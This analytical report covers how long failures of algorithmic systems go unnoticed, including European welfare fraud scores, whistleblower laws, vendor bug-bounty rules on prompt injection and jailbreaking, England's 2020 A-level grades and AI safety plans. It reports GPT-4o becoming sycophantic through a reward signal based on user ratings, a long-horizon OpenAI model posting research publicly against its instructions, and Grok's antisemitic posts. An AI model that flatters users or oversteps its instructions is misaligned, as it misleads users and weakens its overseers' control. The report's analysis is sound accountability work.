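DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 it used a short set of rules, not machine learning, to choose whose addresses to inspect. The rules gave students a higher risk score if they were younger, in vocational education or registered close to their parents' home. In June 2023, the Dutch news organizations Investico, NOS and HOP reported that nearly all the students whom lawyers had defended against fraud accusations had a migration background. The rules did not mention origin and DUO held no data on it, so proving the pattern required matching its records with national statistics. The education minister stopped DUO from using the rules in 2023 and apologized in 2024, and the government set aside €61 million to repay students.

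The evidence from Denmark is weaker. In November 2024, Amnesty International reported that fraud-detection tools at Udbetaling Danmark, the agency that pays most Danish benefits, created mass surveillance and risked discrimination against disabled people, migrants and refugees. One tool looked for claimants with ties to other countries. The agency rejected the criticism. It had not given Amnesty International the demographic data needed to measure outcomes, so the research showed how the tools could discriminate but not how often they did.

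In February 2024, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions internally assessed a machine learning model that vets requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The assessment found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability and nationality, Computer Weekly reports. The public learned of it that December, after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the document. The ten-month delay was in disclosure rather than detection, since the department had found the disparities itself. The department said that a caseworker always makes the decision and that continued use was reasonable. Neither the Danish nor the British agency is known to have withdrawn its tools.

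### The case for secrecy

Agencies say that if they publish their criteria, dishonest claimants will change their answers to avoid a check, which is plausible for some criteria. In France, claimants' income is now filled in automatically from employers' data, and households can correct the figure. According to ethics committee minutes published by CNAF, a household that lowers the figure by €150 in at least two quarterly declarations becomes 2.9 times as likely to be among those targeted. If claimants knew this, a dishonest one could make a single correction instead, but an honest one might be afraid to correct a real mistake.

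The argument that disclosure would help people cheat doesn't work for age or place of birth, which claimants can't change to avoid a check. It also doesn't justify hiding error rates for women and men. Försäkringskassan declined to say how publishing these rates would help anyone cheat. The agency also cited the scale of fraud to justify its secrecy, but it had counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud without investigating intent. With a threshold of four days, the share of faulty applications it counted as deliberate would have fallen from nearly a quarter to just over 6 percent.

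The disclosures so far don't yet provide a good test of whether publishing a model weakens fraud detection. Rotterdam released a model it had stopped using. In France, the amount of fraud detected rose by nearly 20 percent in 2024, the year after the old code came out, and reached €508.8 million in 2025, according to CNAF's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026). These figures show no collapse in detection after the disclosure, but CNAF had hidden some of the criteria still in use, and the total also depends on how hard inspectors look. The figures also predate the publication of the current code in January 2026.

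Random checks could show whether claimants learn to evade the published criteria. If they do, the model's hit rate should fall while the error rate among randomly selected households stays the same or rises. CNAF could compare both rates before and after January 2026.

Under CADA's compromise, an agency releases only old versions of its model, which protects the current criteria but adds to the detection lag. When La Quadrature du Net tested the 2014 code in 2023, CNAF was using a model from 2018. Outsiders who can examine only discarded versions will always find a fault late, and the agency can reply that it has since changed the model. Giving a court or an independent auditor confidential access to the current version would avoid this problem without revealing the criteria to fraudsters.

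### SyRI and public algorithm registers

A Dutch court had considered the argument for secrecy before most of these cases were exposed. SyRI (System Risk Indication) let Dutch authorities combine government data on the residents of whole neighbourhoods and flag people for possible fraud. The state refused to disclose the risk model, saying that people could adjust their behaviour. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. It found that the law lacked adequate safeguards and that nobody outside the government could check whether SyRI discriminated, though it did not find that SyRI had done so. The government did not appeal, but the ruling applied only to the SyRI legislation. Rotterdam used its own model for another year, and DUO kept its rules for three more years.

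Public registers are meant to let people learn about such systems without a lawsuit. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened algorithm registers in 2020, and the Dutch government launched a national one in December 2022. None of the faults described here was discovered through a register, and there is no well-known case of a register entry exposing such a fault. The operator writes the entry, which usually describes a system's purpose and the kinds of data it uses, but detecting the bias required the model itself in Rotterdam and the results of thousands of investigations in Sweden.

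A register could still shorten investigations. La Quadrature du Net first had to confirm a rumour, and the Swedish reporters could not learn how many people the agency's models had flagged. If each entry had to give the date and results of the latest bias test, Rotterdam and CNAF would have had to leave that field blank.

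## Whistleblowers, outside testers and duties to report

The reporters who exposed Europe's welfare scores depended on records that agencies could refuse to hand over. Outsiders can also learn of a fault from an employee who speaks out, a researcher who tests the product, a lawsuit, or a legally required report.

| Channel | Access needed | What it can show | What it usually misses | Main delays |
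|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Internal data and messages | What managers knew, and when | Outcomes that only customers record | Fear of dismissal, confidentiality agreements |
| Outside test | An account or a copy of the system | Errors on chosen inputs | Real users' cases, earlier versions | Terms of use, unanswered reports |
| Lawsuit | A claimant with enough evidence to get past dismissal | Documents and formulas the operator wants to keep private | Anything nobody recorded or asked for | Years of procedure, secrecy orders, settlements |
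| Duty to report | The company's own awareness of the fault | Incidents that fit the legal definition | Faults the company has not noticed | The time before the company notices |

### Why a subtle fault is hard to report

Some employees see a fault early, as Colleen Taylor did in Robodebt, but many see only part of the evidence. Suppose a company advertises that its sepsis model catches 80 percent of cases, and one of its engineers learns that it caught only 20 of 30, or 67 percent, at a pilot hospital. A model that does catch 80 percent would do this badly or worse about 6 percent of the time, so she has reason to worry but little proof. The same rate over 300 cases would practically rule out chance, but those records belong to other hospitals and she may have no right to see them.

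She may also be unable to name a law that the model breaks. An exaggerated brochure might count as deceptive advertising, but a model can be much worse than its buyers assume without anyone having lied. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* why this matters in the United States, which has no single whistleblower law. Federal employees are protected if they report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if it breaks no law. Private-sector workers are generally protected only if they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations.

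Contracts can make it expensive for employees to speak out. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns.

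Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and neither can employees deciding whether to raise their own concerns.

### Whistleblower protection in late 2026

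California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025), covers developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. It protects employees who report violations of the law itself, but it protects warnings about a danger that breaks no law only if the danger is catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

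The statute counts only the harm from a single incident, so it excludes most slow failures. If a medical chatbot contributed to one death a month for ten years, 120 people would die, but no single incident would come near the threshold. The statute also protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious risks, so a customer-support worker who noticed a pattern in complaints would probably not be covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

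The EU's protection is broader. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees. They need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true, and they can go straight to a public authority. If an employer dismisses someone after they report, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. A confidentiality agreement cannot waive these rights.

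The directive also covers conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of a rule. This still requires a rule, and the EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and welfare. Until those requirements apply, someone who reports a biased hiring model may have to rely on another law that the directive covers, such as the General Data Protection Regulation.

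A U.S. Senate bill would close part of the gap in American protections for AI whistleblowers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025, would protect AI workers who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

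Neither version had become law by late November. Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Negotiators were still working on the defense bill later that month, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

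The bill would give workers six years to bring a claim, which suits faults that take years to surface. It offers no financial reward. Its danger test would help the engineer with the sepsis model more than someone who finds software underpaying benefits, because lost money is not obviously a danger to health or safety.

### A test that changed commercial products

An outside tester doesn't need leaked documents if the product is on sale. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. In *Gender Shades* (2018), they reported that each service misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men, for whom no error rate exceeded 0.8 percent.

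Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

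All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Public pressure is a likely reason, since Amazon and Kairos, which sold similar products but were not in that audit, did much worse in 2018. But nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may also have been improving from a worse start. The three named companies also knew what kind of test to expect and could have concentrated on it. Amazon objected that guessing gender is a different task from matching faces to identities, and that the researchers had tested an outdated version of its service.

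The audit measured accuracy on chosen photographs. It could not show how many real people the services had misclassified, what Microsoft's or IBM's customers had done with the results, or when the problem began. A welfare score is even harder for outsiders to test because they cannot buy access to it.

### What vendors accept as a fault

A tester who finds a problem needs somewhere to report it. Many software companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how to report a security flaw, and some run a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found no public reporting channel at 36 percent of the companies. About 40 percent ran a bounty, but only 18 percent mentioned AI problems.

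The companies that did mention AI problems often excluded them. In the table, prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model will read, and jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

| Type of fault | Policy mentions that accept reports |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 of 9 |
| Copying or stealing a model | 9 of 10 |
| Prompt injection | 10 of 14 |
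| Harmful or insecure output | 10 of 22 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 of 11 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 of 7 |

These numbers are small, but the pattern fits the reasons the companies gave. Eight companies excluded reports that showed too little impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five excluded problems that could not be reproduced. Meta's policy, for example, rules out problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced".

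Such rules make sense for a security team, which would get more reports than it could handle if it paid for every wrong answer. They work badly for faults that show only in statistics. A tester would need thousands of applications to demonstrate a small bias in a hiring tool, but only one request to demonstrate a data leak. Piao and colleagues also found that most public incidents involving these vendors concerned content safety, while the policies focused on technical attacks.

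Vendors of data-science and machine-learning platforms, which organizations use to build their own models, were the least likely to have a reporting channel, and 68 percent had none. Even if a vendor had one, a report might not reach the bank or agency whose model was at fault.

Legal risk delays testing too. In a safe-harbour clause, a company promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Such clauses appeared in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 percent of the others. Timetables for replying appeared in 65 percent and 31 percent, respectively. But a promise in a policy doesn't show how the company treats the reports it gets. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier team that warned several makers of commercial language software about one weakness, got little response, and found that most had not fixed it.

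### Lawsuits as a way to get documents

A court can order an operator to hand over material that no employee has leaked and no tester could obtain. When Idaho cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, officials refused to explain the calculation and called the formula a trade secret. Recipients sued in 2012 (*K.W. v. Armstrong*), and a judge ordered the state to explain the cuts. The recipients' experts then learned that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records because of errors and gaps before it built the formula. Although the formula was fairly simple, the court did not rule until 2016 that the system violated the recipients' right to due process.

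Someone has to know enough to sue before a lawsuit can give them access to a system. Derek Mobley had only his own job rejections as evidence when he sued Workday in February 2023, and more than three years later no court had decided whether the software discriminated. Access can also come with conditions. In 2014, Houston teachers sued over performance scores that a private company had calculated for their school district. Their expert saw more of the company's code than any teacher could and still couldn't reproduce the scores.

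A settlement may end a case before the most important documents come out. In Robodebt, many of them surfaced only in the Royal Commission, after the first class action had settled. A public inquiry can demand records without first proving a claim, but a government has to agree to hold one and usually does so only after a scandal.

### Reporting deadlines and when they start

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authority. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A discriminatory welfare score could qualify. American state laws focus on frontier models. According to Fisher Phillips, California's SB 53 requires reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent. New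 York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider, or in some cases the organization using the system, becomes aware of the incident |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
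| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred |

The EU's high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 will have little practical effect on these systems before those dates. The American laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, do not cover benefit formulas or hospital prediction models, so nearly all the long failures in welfare and health care would have fallen outside them.

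All three deadlines start when the company learns of the failure. Suppose a benefits system first wrongly refuses someone on 1 January 2028, and its provider realizes this on 1 January 2030. With a 15-day deadline, the authority hears about it at most 746 days after the refusal. A 72-hour deadline would reduce that to 734 days, a cut of less than 2 percent. Deadlines matter much more when a company finds a fault quickly but is slow to report it. After documenting the Medicare breach, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. A duty to tell the victim within 15 days would have brought the email forward by at least two weeks. SB 53 probably did not require a report of that breach, since nobody was known to have been hurt. Reports under SB 53 also go to California's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the victim.

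A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of a failure can also give the company an incentive not to look for failures. For example, a company that never compares outcomes between groups will seldom find discrimination to report. Penalties for late reports strengthen this incentive unless the law also requires companies to look.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would bar states from setting their own audit and incident-reporting requirements for frontier developers (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In November 2026, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws and to expand incident reporting (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

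### Duties that require looking

Article 72 of the AI Act comes closest to a general duty to look for faults. Providers of high-risk systems must actively collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. A provider that never checked could break the law even if it had no incident to report. Organizations that use these systems must also monitor them and tell the provider about risks they find.

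How much this shortens detection lag will depend on what the plans include. Article 72 doesn't require a random audit or a comparison between groups. Much of the data must come from customers, who may never have recorded the true outcomes. Police forces don't have to share sensitive operational data. A provider could monitor uptime and complaints for years and still miss the kind of fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found in the health-cost score.

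Developers of the most advanced models already have some legal duties to check them for problems. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, assess those risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and send California summaries of the assessments that cover internal use of their models. These checks target severe dangers, so they may miss a small loss of accuracy that affects millions of users.

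A duty to check at fixed intervals applies even when nobody suspects a problem. If a provider had to check 200 randomly chosen decisions every six months, and only 1.5 percent of its decisions were wrong, it would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error in the first check. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary that compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The summary gives applicants a comparison they could not make themselves, but it leaves out age and disability, two of the grounds on which Mobley is suing.

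Compliance has been hard to establish. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that largely replace or heavily influence human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs do. A job applicant can't tell whether an employer that has posted nothing has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

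## Failures exposed within days

The people affected by some failures notice them within hours, without needing a leak, audit or lawsuit. In Bajaj's set of public incidents, one class of failure took minutes or hours to detect on average, while another took months. All five incidents in the slower class were silent.

The table gives the timing of five famous cases.

| System | Release to public exposure | Release to withdrawal | Who noticed |
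|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft's chatbot on Twitter (March 2016) | Hours | Less than 24 hours | Twitter users |
| A-level grading formula, England (August 2020) | Same day | 4 days | Students, parents and teachers |
| Images of people in Google's Gemini app (February 2024) | Up to 3 weeks | About 3 weeks | Users of the app |
| Update to OpenAI's GPT-4o (April 2025) | About 3 days | 4 to 5 days | ChatGPT users |
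| Antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok (July 2025) | Hours | 16 hours | X users and xAI staff |

The two fastest withdrawals involved chatbots that posted in public. One was Microsoft's Tay, which had sent more than 96,000 tweets, many of them replies to strangers, before the company suspended it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft said in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that it had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, but had overlooked the specific attack that a group of users organized. Its experience with XiaoIce, an earlier chatbot with about 40 million users in China, had not prepared it for this attack.

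Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. An update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, and by the next morning staff had seen offensive replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The bot praised Hitler, sometimes without prompting. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that on the evening of 8 July, xAI credited X's millions of users with helping it identify such problems quickly.

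Gemini's pictures, by contrast, went only to the person who asked for them. Google had offered the feature for about three weeks before historically inaccurate images spread online, and it paused the generation of people that same week. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. Some users had probably received such pictures well before they spread online.

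### England's A-level grades

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, including A-levels, which students usually take at 18 and universities use to decide whom to admit. The exam regulator, Ofqual, therefore had to find another way to award grades. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved in each subject, and ranked the students. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the formula that then predicted how many of each grade a school should get in a subject. The formula used the school's past results, adjusted for how well its current students had done in earlier exams. Exam boards awarded those grades in rank order, but gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had few students in the subject.

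Suppose the formula predicts 2 As, 6 Bs, 8 Cs and 4 Ds for a class of 20, but the teacher submitted 5 As, 8 Bs and 7 Cs.

| Rank in class | Teacher's grade | Final grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A | A |
| 3–5 | A | B |
| 6–8 | B | B |
| 9–13 | B | C |
| 14–16 | C | C |
| 17–20 | C | D |

Twelve of the 20 students get a lower grade than their teacher submitted. The third-ranked student gets a B however able she is, because the prediction for her school allows only two As.

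Ofqual did not use the teachers' grades alone because they would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7 to 13.9 percent in a single year. It tested 11 or 12 versions of the formula on earlier data and chose the most accurate. In 51 of the 55 subjects tested, the predictions were within one grade for more than 90 percent of students. This measure counts a B in place of an A as accurate, although a student can lose a university place over that difference.

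On 13 August students learned that the exam boards had lowered teachers' grades for 39.1 percent of 718,276 A-level entries and raised them for 2.2 percent. The counts in Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) imply that about two-thirds of the 274,566 students had at least one result lowered. These students could compare results with their classmates that morning, whereas an American taxpayer facing an audit may know nobody else in the same position.

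The damage also reached families with influence. Exam boards lowered grades for 45.6 percent of entries at further education colleges and 33.8 percent at independent schools, most of which charge fees. Students planned protests and some sought legal action, according to Tes' *A-level and GCSE grades U-turn* (2020), and many wrote to members of parliament.

Ofqual had known for months that some grades would be wrong. In March it had advised ministers that holding exams with social distancing, or delaying them, would be better than calculating grades. In June it was studying anomalies such as strong students at historically weak schools, which Ofqual (2020) estimated affected about 0.2 percent of grades. Its lawyers advised that adding rules to correct these in advance would be arbitrary, so Ofqual relied on appeals. In July, Tes' *MPs warn of 2020 GCSE and A-level grading bias* (2020) reported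 that a parliamentary committee wanted the model's details published immediately. Scotland released results from a similar system on 4 August and reversed 124,000 of them a week later. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* concludes that regulators across the UK had done little human review of individual results, and that the outcry over large gaps between grades and teachers' predictions was predictable.

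The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told the Times on 15 August there would be "no U-turn", according to AOL's *How the Government's exam results U-turn unfolded* (2020). Late that night Ofqual's board met and realized that teachers' grades were probably the only option, as its chair, Roger Taylor, later told the House of Commons Education Committee's inquiry *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). The detection lag was therefore about two days, or zero if what Ofqual knew in June counts as detection. At 4 pm on 17 August Ofqual announced that students would get their teachers' grades. Results for GCSEs, the exams students take at 16, had not yet come out, so those students never received lowered grades.

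Taylor did not accept that the formula had malfunctioned. He asked the committee to imagine 1,000 students who each have an 80 percent chance of an A. In a normal year, 200 of them would miss it in the exam. The formula in effect chose those 200 in advance, so the total number of As could be right even though each of the 200 had good reason to expect one. Williamson gave a different reason for the reversal, citing "more significant inconsistencies than can be resolved through an appeals process", as quoted in Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. Nobody can determine how many grades were wrong, because the exams that would have shown the correct grades never took place.

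### The GPT-4o update

An OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update trained the model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. It added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

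| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off |
| Evaluation for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

The user trial had produced good results, while the experts had only an impression that something was wrong. OpenAI released the update despite their doubts, and later called this "the wrong call". The trial was badly suited to catching the fault because people often like to hear that they are right, so a model could do better in it by being more flattering.

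The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew from user feedback and internal data that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Users had noticed the change even though OpenAI had expected it to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

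The number of users probably helps explain why the public caught what the trial had missed. Suppose one user in 10,000 gets a reply alarming enough to post online. A trial with 5,000 users would probably produce no such post, while 100 million users would produce about 10,000. Such rare replies barely change an average rating, but a screenshot of one can reach millions of people. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that by 30 April several journalists had contacted him about the story.

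OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and might let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to block releases if experts had doubts, even when the metrics were good.

### Features that speed detection

The table compares these two cases with the American health-cost score. Researchers reported the score's racial bias about six years after the earliest records they studied.

| Feature | A-level grades | GPT-4o update | Health-cost score |
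|---|---|---|---|
| Output anyone can see | Every student received the grades | Replies appeared on users' screens | Patients might not know that they had a score |
| Ready comparison | The teacher's grade | The previous version's replies | The health of other patients with the same score |
| No expertise needed | Yes | Yes | No, it took statistical analysis |
| Easy repetition | No, but classmates had similar results | Yes, anyone could try similar prompts | No, outsiders needed a hospital's data |
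| Many people affected at once | Most A-level students, on one morning | ChatGPT users, within two days | Many patients, but over several years |
| Victims with a voice | Families could press their members of parliament | Users could post examples and reach journalists | Patients could not protest about a programme they had never heard of |

The A-level case shows that missing labels don't fully explain detection lag. No student's true grade was ever known, yet the failure became public on the first day because students could compare their results with their teachers' estimates. Those estimates were too generous on average, so this kind of comparison can speed up a false alarm as easily as a real one.

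OpenAI had no release test for GPT-4o's flattery, much as many hospitals had no local test of their sepsis model, but the fault was exposed within days because users could see it for themselves. Poor monitoring matters most when the people affected can't check for faults themselves.

A visible failure can still continue if no one acts on it. Robodebt continued through three years of public complaints, while the A-level students got their way in four days. The students probably had more political influence, but university places also depended on a quick decision, and the government already had replacement grades. OpenAI likewise had an earlier version to restore. Having a replacement ready makes a faulty system much easier to withdraw, though it doesn't help anyone find the fault.

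Failures without most of these features can still end quickly if someone is already looking, as happened with Anthropic's instruction to make Claude Code's messages shorter.

### What quick exposure leaves behind

These cases are easy to find because they are famous, and the press prefers failures that readers can see at a glance. Famous failures would therefore tend to share these features even if the features didn't speed up detection. A fair test would include failures that had the same features but still ran for a long time. The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa may be one, since anybody could read its advice, yet up to fifteen months passed before an activist exposed it.

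Withdrawing a system can also cut short the debate about why it failed. xAI blamed Grok's posts on outdated instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and removed those instructions. But on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through such instructions and that "too much garbage" was coming from the underlying model (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). Both explanations may be partly right. If Musk's is, removing the instructions stopped the worst posts but left a problem in the underlying model.

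In England, the remedy increased private schools' advantage. Critics had already objected that the formula favoured these schools, whose small classes more often kept their teachers' generous grades. Ofqual had known about this but found no solution. The table gives the share of A-level entries graded A or above.

| | Independent schools | Sixth-form colleges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 exams | 43.3% | 21.9% | 21.4 points |
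| 2020 formula | 48.7% | 22.0% | 26.7 points |
| 2020 final grades | 60.4% | 31.5% | 28.9 points |

After the reversal, students who thought their teachers had underrated them also had little recourse. They could appeal if a teacher had been biased or plainly unreasonable, but not over an ordinary difference of judgment, and they had no independent evidence to support their case. By September one member of the committee was receiving more complaints about the reversal than about the original A-level results.

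The three-day lag for GPT-4o applies only to a sudden increase in sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk "for a while" before the April update, so the tendency may already have been present. Restoring the previous version removed the increase. Users would have found a milder form harder to notice, because they had no abrupt change to compare it with.

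## What detection lag does to safety plans that learn from failures

OpenAI withdrew the update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days of releasing it, and promised new tests for the same fault. Many people in AI safety hope to handle more dangerous systems in the same way, by learning from small failures before large ones happen. Under iterative deployment, a company releases systems one at a time and tries to fix the problems of each before releasing the next. Others hope for a warning shot, which is a visible failure short of catastrophe that leads people to act on a larger danger. Both plans depend on someone noticing the failure in time.

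### The case for learning from failures

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". The company described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is generally smarter than humans. By deploying weaker systems first, OpenAI hoped to avoid having only one chance to get things right, and to let society decide what it wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

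OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) argues that if AI improves gradually, a developer can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. If AGI instead arrived in a sudden leap, developers would have to treat today's weaker systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to justify.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the 2025 statement tilted the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy-lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025). Detection lag strengthens his objection because nobody has that evidence while a failure is undetected, so a company that waits for it will keep releasing models.

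OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the best example in the plan's favour. The company gave some employees access to a model built to work alone for long periods, and it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". But early detection did not undo everything, because the model had posted a research result publicly, against its instructions, and other researchers used the method before OpenAI could take the post down.

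Hoping for warning shots is less of a plan, because nobody controls when they happen. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, early arguments about AI safety often assumed there would be no meaningful public failure before a catastrophe. That assumption now looks less certain, but almost nobody is preparing for such a failure. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, recalls people on her own side telling her that "we just have to hope for warning shots". She calls this hope a fantasy of easy support.

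### Four premises

Both plans rest on the same four premises, and a long lag weakens each of them.

| Premise | Effect of a long lag |
|---|---|
| Failures happen first while the stakes are low | The stakes can rise while the failure continues, as more people come to depend on the system |
| Someone notices them | Nobody able to act has done so until the lag ends |
| People understand the cause | Records disappear, memories fade and newer faults obscure the old one |
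| People respond before a more capable system arrives | The lag uses up the time available for a response |

Noticing a failure quickly is not enough if people misunderstand it. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* argues that AI companies retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare instead of finding out exactly what went wrong. Its example is flattery, which was still a problem in August 2025, four months after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. The detection lag for that update was about three days, so faster detection would have made little difference.

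### How far AI advances during a lag

One measure of progress is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In May and June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic each estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. If it doubles every *d* days, then during a lag of *L* days it grows by a factor of

2^(*L* / *d*)

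The table applies this to the record lags that Allmendinger and colleagues found. The last column shows what would happen if progress slowed to half its current rate.

| Record lag | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days (lower quartile) | 1.03 times | 1.01 times |
| 117 days (median) | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 485 days (upper quartile) | 16 times | 4 times |

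Suppose the best systems can handle 10-hour tasks when a failure begins. After 117 days, or about one doubling, they can handle tasks of nearly 20 hours. After 485 days, or about four doublings, they can handle tasks of about 160 hours, or four working weeks. A developer who discovers the failure only then is learning about a system much weaker than the current best. The lesson may still apply, but in its 2025 statement OpenAI described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

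Record lag is only a rough stand-in for detection lag, and right truncation probably makes it look too short. The incidents behind these figures also include deepfakes and car crashes, so the median for the most advanced systems could be different. Most importantly, task length doesn't measure danger. A system that can handle tasks 16 times as long isn't 16 times as dangerous, and the extra ability may make no difference to a hospital's sepsis alerts.

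A developer can also slow down. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. These pauses gave staff time to repair weaknesses they already knew about, but were much too short for anyone to notice a failure with a 117-day lag.

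### The agent incidents of 2026

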